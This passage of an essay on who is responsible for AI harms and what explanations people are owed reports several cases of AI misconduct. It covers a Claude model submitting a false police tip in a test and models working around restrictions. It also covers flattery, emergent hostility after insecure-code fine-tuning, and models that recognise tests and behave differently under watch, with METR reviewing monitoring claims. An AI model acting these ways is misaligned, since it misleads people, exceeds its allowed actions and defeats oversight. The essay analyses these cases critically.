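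"The AI did it by itself" is informative when it rules out causes that people would otherwise suspect. Knowing that nobody had told the first insecure-code models to recommend crimes led researchers to look inside the models instead of searching the data for a hidden command. Saying the same about Grok in July would have drawn their attention away from the instructions that xAI later blamed.

With GPT-4o, the phrase would be true in one sense but would leave out the most important decision. Nobody at OpenAI intended the flattery, but people there knew about testers' doubts as well as the good user ratings, and chose to launch. Blaming a person can also hide a decision. If somebody changed Grok's prompt without permission in May, xAI's procedures also allowed a single unauthorised change to reach the public.

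What counts as unforeseen also changes over time. Betley and colleagues could fairly say that the hostile answers surprised them, but a company that fine-tunes a model on insecure code today has had ample warning. So has a developer who trains a new model on the output of a misbehaving copy. If the new model misbehaves too, the developer may truthfully say that nobody wanted this and that the data contained no instruction to misbehave, but somebody still chose to train it on that copy's output.

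## Who is responsible when no one can explain the output

A developer who says that nobody at the company wanted or foresaw what a model did may be telling the truth. Some philosophers conclude that it would then be unfair to hold anybody responsible, and they call the result a responsibility gap.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) introduced the idea with several examples of machines that learn. One is a set of lifts in an office tower that adapts to traffic by trial and error. One day the lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a missed meeting and a large financial loss. The manufacturer can say that training has changed the lifts' settings since the sale, so it could neither predict nor prevent the delay. The building's managers were even less able to predict or prevent it.

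The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon killed soldiers who were trying to surrender, it might be unfair to blame the programmers or the commanding officer, and it would make no sense to punish the weapon.

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could have controlled or foreseen it.
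2. The makers of a learning system can't foresee its particular outputs.
3. Its users can't foresee them either.
4. So for some outputs, nobody is responsible.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. Matthias thought society couldn't do without learning machines, because no simpler program could manage tasks like medical diagnosis. He thought morality and the law would have to adapt.

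### Foreseeing a kind of harm

A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child might run into the road, or whether any child will. We blame the driver anyway, because anyone can foresee that kind of accident. Makers of learning systems are often in a similar position. A company can know its spam filter's error rate, for example, without knowing which legitimate messages it will block.

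Matthias considered this reply and rejected it. If 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, he wrote, that guarantees nothing about any particular lift, so the figure doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But people can be responsible for taking a risk without being certain of the result, and one of his own examples shows this. It is a program that looks for lung cancer in images of cells, and its programmers deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. Suppose they had tried two settings on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom had cancer:

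| Setting | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 20 |
| Cautious | 1 | 100 |

Whoever picks the cautious setting knows that about 100 healthy people in every 1,000 patients will get frightening news. Matthias says it would be unjust to hold the programmers responsible for these errors, since they did the best they could. That may be right, but because they made a sensible choice, not because they couldn't foresee its effects. If they had picked the balanced setting to save money on follow-up tests, we could blame them for nine more missed cancers even though we couldn't explain any of them.

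Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can answer that sometimes even the kind of harm is new, as it was when researchers first trained a model on insecure code. The argument would have had some force if a company had released that model and somebody had committed a crime on its advice. But such a gap closes once somebody publishes the first case.

Matthias also expected useful machines to keep learning while in use, so no test before the sale could cover their later behaviour. Most of today's chatbots don't learn in use, so developers can test the same weights they release. They still can't test every prompt, but they have more control than the manufacturer of the lifts.

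Matthias says that users are normally responsible for how they use a machine because its operating manual describes what it will do. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the ordinary way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. But no manual can list everything a learning system might do.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that using a system known to be unpredictable may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to be dangerous. They describe security software that wrongly marks an unarmed person as a threat. The mistake does no harm if someone checks the camera footage before acting, but if the software controls a weapon, there may be nobody who can stop it in time. The person who connects it to the weapon can expect it to misidentify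 somebody, even without knowing whom.

Human checks don't always help, as Wood and Rebera accept. Nobody is fast enough to step in during high-frequency trading, for example. Matthias's cancer program was meant for rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If a clinic there made a nurse sign every diagnosis, it would have someone to blame, but the nurse would have no more control than before. That lack of control is a good reason not to blame the nurse, but it doesn't excuse whoever designed the arrangement.

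### Blame, answers and money

The law often holds people responsible for things they neither controlled nor foresaw. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a state bill, gives some examples. Employers are liable for harm their employees cause in the course of their duties, and owners of dangerous animals may have to pay for injuries even if they took every precaution.

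Defenders of the gap can reply that these rules only settle who pays. A bus company may have to compensate a pedestrian even though it did nothing wrong, but there is usually a careless driver to blame. When a machine causes the harm, there may be no one to blame.

This reply is correct, but it narrows the argument. "Responsible" can mean deserving blame, having to answer for what happened, or having to pay for it. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but one of his examples separates them. A NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control during a sandstorm, when signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. In other words, nobody deserves blame, but taxpayers have paid for the vehicle, and NASA would surely have to explain to them how it was lost.

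The argument for a responsibility gap, if it works, applies only to blame. It doesn't excuse a company from paying compensation or answering questions. A company that can't explain its model's weights can still say what it tested, what it knew and who approved the release. This doesn't settle what the people affected are entitled to be told.

A gap in blame can matter even when somebody pays for the harm. Nobody is to blame for lightning, but a machine often does a job that a person used to do. A soldier who shoots people as they surrender commits a crime. If an autonomous weapon kills them instead, the government may compensate their families, but there may be nobody to prosecute for murder. An army might even prefer the weapon for that reason. We could blame the commander who sent it, though probably for recklessness and not for murder, so Sparrow's example is harder to answer than the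 one about the lifts.

### The decision to use a system

Matthias looks for someone who controlled the particular output. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, instead thinks responsibility depends on how people use a tool, not on the details of the tool. People build or buy a system for some purpose, and before using it they have to decide that it is good enough for it. Others can examine their reasons even if nobody can explain how the system reached a particular output. Kroll therefore calls the claim that computer systems are inscrutable a "category error", because it attributes to the machine values that belong to the people who designed and used it.

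Online advertising is one of his examples. It is hard to say why someone saw a particular advertisement at a particular moment. But advertising companies know how often people click, and they spend heavily on these systems because they are profitable. A company that measures its profits this carefully can hardly claim that its system is too mysterious to check for anything else.

Kroll also imagines a lender whose model learns that well-dressed applicants tend to have higher incomes. The pattern may be real, but nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and an applicant could easily borrow a suit. Kroll says proper checks should lead the lender to reject this model. The lender could run these checks without reading any weights, for example by giving the model the same application with different clothes.

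Kroll calls it malpractice when a company puts an inadequate system into use. Doctors can't foresee how every treatment will turn out, but we still punish those whose care falls below an accepted standard. In Kroll's view, arguing that a system's effects are unforeseeable "pre-apologizes for that system's failures." What people can foresee also depends on what they know. Kroll suggests that activists and journalism scholars might have expected fake news on social media long before programmers did, so a company that consulted only its programmers would have a poor excuse for not foreseeing it.

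I find this convincing about responsibility but less convincing about understanding. Kroll calls algorithms "fundamentally understandable", but much of his evidence is that we can find out why people built them and how well they perform. Tests can reveal a lot about a system's behaviour, but they mostly find problems that somebody thought to look for. General-purpose chatbots are harder to test. A lender can compare a credit model's predictions with actual repayments, but people use the same chatbot for homework, legal questions and company, and no single test shows that it is fit for all of them. Developers also have no settled standard of care like the one in medicine. Kroll could fairly answer that developers are responsible for choosing to release a product for every purpose at once.

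Kroll and Matthias disagree less than their titles suggest. In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without a proper warning about the dangers, but he calls this "a different point", while Kroll treats it as the main one. If a company tests its product thoroughly and warns its customers, and the product still injures somebody in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the company isn't guilty of malpractice by Kroll's standard. So he too leaves some harms for which nobody is to blame, even though somebody still has to bear the loss.

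### What the programmer knew

In April 2017 a technical fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, left its market with very few offers. A trading program run by another company, B2C2, then sold the currency ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the usual price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price. That argument could succeed only if B2C2 had known about the mistake. But the trades were automatic, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

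In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal considered the programmer's state of mind. The trading programs were deterministic, meaning they always did the same thing in the same circumstances, so the majority treated them as carrying out their programmers' decisions. B2C2's programmer had entered a price of ten bitcoin per ether for when the program lacked market data. The majority found that he had not done this to exploit someone else's mistake, and B2C2 won.

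The case left open what courts should do about learning systems. The trial judge had remarked that the law would need to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. The important difference between such a system and the program in *Quoine* is whether a programmer chose the output. The programmer's knowledge was useful evidence in *Quoine* because he had typed in the price. If training had produced the same price, there might have been no programmer with any opinion about it. Determinism does not separate the two cases, because a trained network with frozen weights and no random choices is also deterministic.

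A court could instead ask what the developers expected the training to produce, or what the company running the program knew at the time of the trades. Under either approach, a company would benefit from learning little about its own system, because it would be liable only for what its staff knew. A rule based on what they should have known would avoid this problem, but it would require a standard of care, which AI developers still lack.

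### A chatbot's promise

In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral, and Air Canada's chatbot said that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline required passengers to apply before the flight, and it refused to pay. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, quotes a BBC report in which the airline argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees.

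In the passage that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the tribunal says the airline was in effect arguing that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The case became famous because the airline was reported to have used that phrase itself. The tribunal called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

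Air Canada was held responsible for the chatbot's wrong answer because it had put the chatbot on its website to answer passengers' questions. Nobody had to explain why the chatbot made the mistake. But this was an easy case, because the airline had written the rule that the chatbot got wrong and could have checked the answer against it. A small-claims ruling also doesn't settle the law for other courts.

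### California and the autonomy defence

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, rules out this kind of defence. If a plaintiff blames an AI system for some harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." The law was a precaution, since the Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever succeeded with that argument.

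Several industry groups opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress complained that it limited defendants' arguments before California had worked out when people could sue over AI, and warned that a flood of lawsuits would drive away investment. TechNet feared strict liability, under which a company has to pay however careful it has been. The Assembly committee replied that the bill didn't change the grounds for liability.

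TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce made a better objection to the version the Senate committee considered in June 2025. They said courts might read it as banning all evidence about an AI system, even evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was partly at fault. The final law addresses these concerns almost word for word by allowing any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability," and evidence about the fault of other people.

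Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian in San Diego. The company can't defend itself by saying the robot chose its own route. But to win a negligence suit, the pedestrian still has to show that the company failed to take ordinary care and that this failure caused the injury. In its defense, the company can produce its test records, or evidence that a passer-by had just kicked the robot.

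The exceptions also let defendants still use part of the argument for a responsibility gap in court. In May 2025 the Assembly committee quoted another committee's view that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. Under the final wording, a company can't say that the robot did it by itself, but it can say that it tested the robot carefully and nobody could have foreseen the accident, which was always the stronger defence. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, quotes Krell, who introduced the bill, calling it "a simple but powerful guardrail". But it seems to do little beyond preventing companies from escaping liability by blaming the machine.

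### Defective software in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to compensate people for injuries and certain other damage that a defective product causes, whether or not anybody was careless. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while rules from 1985 still cover earlier ones.

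People who sue normally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them. This can be very hard if even the manufacturer can't explain what the product did. The directive therefore helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If they show that a defect probably existed, or that it probably caused the harm, the court presumes the part they can't prove, and the manufacturer has to disprove it. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

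Suppose an insulin pump that uses a neural network gives a patient a dangerous dose. The patient could not trace the dose through the weights, and might once have lost the case for that reason. Under the new rules, the patient could use the pump's records and a doctor's evidence to show that a defect was likely. The manufacturer would then have to show that the pump was not defective, so the lack of an explanation for the dose would count against the manufacturer.

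The directive also requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. So the excuse Matthias gave the lift manufacturer would no longer be enough by itself. Manufacturers can still generally escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. The executive on the 34th floor would get nothing under the directive, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

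### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected webpages. On this one it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about the case. The website's records listed the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

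The model only executed its program. People can also say that it acted by itself, in the sense that nobody picked the website or wanted to mislead the police. But neither statement settles who is responsible, because both would be true whether Anthropic had taken every possible precaution or none.

The case for a responsibility gap is weak here. Anthropic both made and ran the model, so there was no separate user to share the responsibility. Its staff could hardly have predicted this particular tip, but a model that makes up tasks and performs them on random webpages will sooner or later find a form that matters to somebody, such as a complaint or a job application. People can foresee this without knowing anything about the model's weights.

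Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes their real-world impact as minimal. According to Fortune, the company attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction when it should stop. The false tip looks more like an overly literal attempt to do the task. If so, the people who wrote the task and gave the model access to live websites contributed at least as much to the result as any persistence the model had learned.

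Kroll would ask what the exercise was for and whether it needed real websites. Anthropic's response supports this approach. The company said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, but it also took the simpler step of cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This prevents those tests from producing another false tip, even if nobody ever finds out why the model wrote the first one.

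The tip never reached a detective, so there was little harm to compensate. Suppose instead that it had named an innocent man, detectives had questioned him at work, and he had lost his job. If he sued under California law, Anthropic couldn't defend itself by saying Claude had acted autonomously. He would still need grounds for a claim, such as negligence, and Anthropic could argue that the detectives should have checked the tip first.

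We can reasonably blame a company for carelessness if it lets a model submit forms on random websites without adequate safeguards. But deliberately sending the police a false tip is worse than carelessness, and as far as anyone has reported, nobody at Anthropic knew about this tip when the model sent it. If a court looked for a guilty mind among the people behind the model, as the judges in *Quoine* looked to the programmer, it would probably not find one. So there may be a gap in responsibility after all, but only for the kind of blame that depends on lying.

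Anthropic took responsibility for the tip by telling the police and publishing a report. The complaint in Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) is that the company took months to tell them. The difficulty of explaining neural networks does not excuse that delay, because a company can keep and read a list of the forms its model submits without understanding the model's weights.

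## What explanation people are owed, and what can stand in for it

Someone who asks why a bank refused them a loan may want to know how the bank's model works in general, why it gave this output, what would have changed the output, or why the decision was justified. People use the word "explanation" for all four, and a bank may be able to give some but not others.

### One refusal explained four ways

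In an invented example, a lender uses a secret formula that adds two points for each missed payment and subtracts one for each year at the same address. The lender refuses anyone with more than five points. An applicant with four missed payments and one year at the same address scores 8 − 1 = 7, so the lender refuses the loan.

The lender can explain how its model works in general by publishing the formula. It can explain this output by saying that the missed payments added eight points and the year at the address took off one. It can also say that the applicant would have had five points and received the loan with either three missed payments or three years at the address.

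None of this justifies the refusal. To justify it, the lender needs evidence that the formula picks out people who don't repay, and an argument that using it is fair. Suppose the lender once lent to everybody, and 30% of borrowers with more than five points failed to repay, compared with 6% of the rest. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means that about 70% of the people the lender now refuses would have repaid. Nor do these figures show whether it is fair to penalise someone who moved house to find work.

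Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that takes in 100 facts about each applicant.

| Question | With the formula | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work? | Publish the rule | Describe the data, the objective and some broad tendencies |
| Why did it give this output? | Add up the points | Give a partial answer, after experiments on the model |
| What would have changed the output? | Work out how to get down to five points | Run the model on altered applications |
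| Was the decision justified? | Show repayment records and argue that the rule is fair | Do the same |

Using the network makes it much harder to explain how the model works and why it gave this output, but affects the other two answers less. The lender could have a chatbot write a reason for each refusal, but models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, as Claude's explanation of how it did addition showed.

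### What would have changed the decision

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that companies give people "counterfactual explanations", which describe the smallest change to the facts that would have led to a different decision. They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, challenge it, or get a better result next time.

Let x be the real application, f the model and y′ the output the applicant wanted. A computer searches for an altered application, x′, that makes this sum as small as possible:

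λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared part is the same kind of error as in the one-weight model, and it shrinks as the output for the altered application approaches the desired output. The other part, d, measures how far the altered application is from the real one. λ sets how much the error counts, and the computer raises λ until the output is close enough. Unlike training, this search changes the example and keeps the weights fixed. It doesn't require knowing what any weight does, and someone who can only run the model can search by trial and error.

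The result depends on how one measures distance, such as whether one missed payment fewer counts as a smaller change than two more years at an address. Wachter and her colleagues suggested dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies between people. If applicants typically differ from the median by one missed payment and four years at an address, the changes come to 1 and 0.5, so the explanation should mention the address. If applicants move more often and typically differ by only one year, the changes come to 1 and 2, so the explanation for the same applicant under the same formula should mention the missed payments.

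A lender could also give several counterfactuals, or pick the one that suits it. If it is embarrassed about counting addresses, it can truthfully mention only the missed payments. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, and if they wait two years, the lender may have retrained its model by then. Changing one fact can also change others. An applicant who needs a higher income might take a better-paid job in another city and lose the points for staying at the same address.

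Counterfactuals can expose discrimination if someone thinks to look for it. If changing only the applicant's nationality changed the decision, that would be strong evidence of discrimination. But if the model relies on a postcode where most residents are foreign, changing the nationality may make no difference, and the lender will appear to have done nothing wrong.

### A phone contract in Vienna

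European law gives some people a right to an explanation, and the EU's highest court ruled on what that right includes in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. According to the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator turned down a customer, known as CK, after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. Yet the score the agency later disclosed to her showed very good credit standing. The agency said it had given certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting" and that trade secrecy protected the rest.

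In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The agency gave CK no more information, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to court again. That court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get the data about her, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

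In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step in detail would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The agency couldn't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse. The judges said a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different data about her would have changed the result.

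The words "actually applied" matter because the agency's account didn't seem to match what had happened. If the mismatch was real, the agency had to explain it. But the court's emphasis on plain language can make an explanation harder to check. The expert's list was long because the Austrian judges wanted CK to be able to check the explanation, and one short enough for most people to understand is usually too short for that.

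The court partly addressed this difficulty by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A judge might therefore read the formula while CK receives only a summary. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release about the ruling, notes that the Austrian court still has to decide the dispute.

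The ruling requires the agency to explain how it reached its result, but not to show that the result was fair. CK might learn that her age or address had lowered her score, but she would still have to argue separately that this was wrong. The explanation is meant to let her make that argument.

The right also applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every result. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court made this harder by treating the score itself as the automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

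### Newer rules and older ones

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions made partly by people. If someone uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects a person, that person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

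It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the privacy think tank FPF, reports that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that amendments published in July postponed the rules for classifying and controlling high-risk systems. The rules for credit scoring and other listed uses now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it seems to be in force already. But a lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. CK's right under the GDPR doesn't depend on when the AI Act's rules take effect.

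In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under the act's implementing regulation, a lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low. The lender would have to give the invented applicant the main reasons, such as missed payments and perhaps length of residence, even if one of them was embarrassing to the lender. It wouldn't have to say how many missed payments it would have accepted, so the notice would be less useful than a counterfactual to someone planning to apply again.

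In guidance issued in 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they had to give accurate, specific reasons even if their models were complex, and that they couldn't just tick the nearest reason on a sample form. The bureau can withdraw its guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation.

### Secrecy treated as complexity

Eric Loomis had less success than CK in challenging a secret score. He pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. In sentencing him to six years in prison, the judge referred to a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. The report rated Loomis high risk. He argued that relying on the score was unfair because the company that made COMPAS wouldn't reveal how it weighed the answers used to calculate the score.

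In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the accuracy of the information used in the score, which came from public records and his own answers. But it ruled that a score could not be the deciding factor in a sentence, and that reports had to warn judges that the company kept its method secret.

Checking the information behind a score is much less useful without knowing the weights. Suppose the invented lender's file on the refused applicant contains one mistake. If the file lists four missed payments but the applicant missed three, the correct score is 5 and the refusal was wrong. If the file lists one year at the address but the applicant spent two years there, the correct score is 6 and the refusal stands. Someone who sees only the file can find the mistake but can't tell whether it is worth an appeal.

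Although COMPAS often appears in discussions of black-box AI, its documentation indicates that it is secret rather than too complicated to understand, according to a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that Doboszewski and Elder cite. As with the invented lender, publishing the formula would have removed most of the opacity. Shirley Abrahamson, one of the Wisconsin justices, complained that the court didn't understand the tool. Under the EU ruling, a court in that position could at least have demanded to see how it worked.

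### Simple models or tested ones

Rudin's main argument is that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are simple enough to understand from the start, instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation of a black box is usually a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the second model always agreed with the original, it could replace it. If it agrees in 90% of cases, one person in ten gets a reason for a decision that the original didn't make.

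Rudin also denies that simple models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income or age. In her research, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. This is good evidence against using a secret or complicated model for sentencing. The result doesn't help much with photographs or ordinary language, because nobody has found a short list of rules that can recognise a tumour or hold a conversation.

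The philosopher Alex John London argued in the same year that medicine shouldn't insist on explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies moods. They had good reason to use both because the drugs worked. London thinks doctors should ask for similar evidence about a model, from careful tests of how well it does a particular job.

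Explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats were associated with sudden death. The reasoning was sensible, but in a large trial conducted later, patients died more often on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

Doboszewski and Elder describe a general version of this view, called computational reliabilism, which holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if those results are trustworthy most of the time, whether or not people understand the system. They see little need to develop more explainable models where independent checks are available, as they can be for images of black holes.

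Ordinary testing can miss problems like the one Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research described in an article in Communications of the ACM. A model meant to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital associated a history of asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients got medical care sooner, which improved their chances.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients died, compared with 10% of other patients, but that 20% of the asthma patients would have died without prompt care. Developers who tested the model on records they had held back would find the same 5% and conclude that the model was right. If a hospital then used the model to send asthma patients home, it could quadruple their death rate. Someone who could read the model would notice the problem before it harmed anybody.

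London could reply that this was a poor test, and that a proper trial would compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors didn't. That's true, but the trial might find the mistake only after some patients had died. Deleting the asthma entry from the data doesn't solve the problem, because the model can learn the same false lesson from other facts correlated with asthma. Caruana recommends leaving such facts in until someone has examined what the model does with them, which also favours models that people can read.

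On loans and sentencing, Rudin has the better argument, since a model that people can read may do as well there as one they can't. But when a complex model is clearly better at spotting tumours, in tests that resemble how the hospital will use it, a patient would lose more by getting the weaker model than by going without an explanation.

### Are machines held to a higher standard?

The judge who sentenced Loomis gave reasons in court, and other judges could review them. Nobody asked for a description of what happened in the judge's brain, so critics who demand a full account of how a network works are asking for more than they ask of officials.

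The law usually expects officials to justify their decisions and allow people to challenge them, and we can ask the same of a lender that uses a neural network. An official's reasons are useful even if they aren't the real causes of the decision. If an official says that three missed payments are acceptable, the next applicant with three can demand the same treatment. A company that publishes its criteria makes a similar commitment, but it has to test whether its network follows them.

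There is still a good argument for testing machines more strictly than people. A lender can run the same application a thousand times with different addresses and see what changes, whereas a loan officer would soon recognise the application. Because the test is so easy to run on a machine, a lender has less excuse for skipping it. Caruana guesses that people will eventually hold machine learning to a higher standard than humans, and gives flying as an example of how safe automation can make an activity.

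### What testing and records can replace

Kroll wants rules to focus less on explaining each output and more on how a company designs and tests its systems. Aircraft engineers, for instance, begin with requirements the plane must always meet, such as a pilot's control moving the right part of the plane. They may then fit several motors to that part in case one fails. Inspectors can review the requirements and the test results even if they would struggle to follow the software.

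Tests can also reveal unfairness that individual explanations miss. Hanna Wallach, also of Microsoft Research, warns that a model with 95% accuracy may be making nearly all its mistakes about one group. If 900 of 1,000 applicants belong to a majority, a model could be right about all 900 and only 50 of the other 100 and still be 95% accurate. Each applicant could receive an accurate counterfactual without learning of the pattern. Kroll similarly says that a right to an explanation avoids the question of fairness between groups.

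Records can show whether a company followed its own rules. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for some of its contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted eleven months. Someone could have discovered the gap by checking which conversations the filters had processed, without knowing anything about the model's weights.

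Good test results are a reason to allow a system into use, but the people it affects still need explanations to challenge its mistakes. CK, for example, can't learn from testing and records why she was refused a phone contract. Even if an agency proved that its scores were right 99% of the time, she would need to know which facts about her it had used before she could show that one of them was wrong.

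### An outside review of Anthropic

Companies that make general-purpose models also have to convince outsiders that the models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the danger from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company called the risk low, whereas in February it had called it very low.

Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knows about is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour in general. It also argues that if a model does misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards will probably limit the damage. The company bases these claims partly on its experience of earlier models, tests of the current ones and information about how it trained them.

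METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability will become a weaker reason as models improve.

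They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples the company had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Testing is less conclusive for a language model than for the drugs London discusses, because a drug works the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. A language model also does the same calculation whenever it gets the same input, but test prompts often differ from real ones. A model that has learned to tell them apart could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. METR (2026) had also warned, in a March review of an earlier model, that this might weaken test results.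 Researchers may be able to learn more by looking inside a model for signs that it treats a prompt as a test.

Outside auditors don't yet agree on how to settle such questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a published safety test, it is hard to tell whether training has made it safer or only taught it to do well on the test.

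Auditors also depend on what a company shows them. The October review relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to block publication. Anthropic didn't remove anything, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. That month, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR would get much broader access.

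METR had more access when it examined another risk, that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. This resembles the EU court's solution for trade secrets, in which someone trustworthy sees the evidence but the public doesn't. However, in CK's case a court or an authority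 decides what stays secret, whereas Anthropic made that decision itself.
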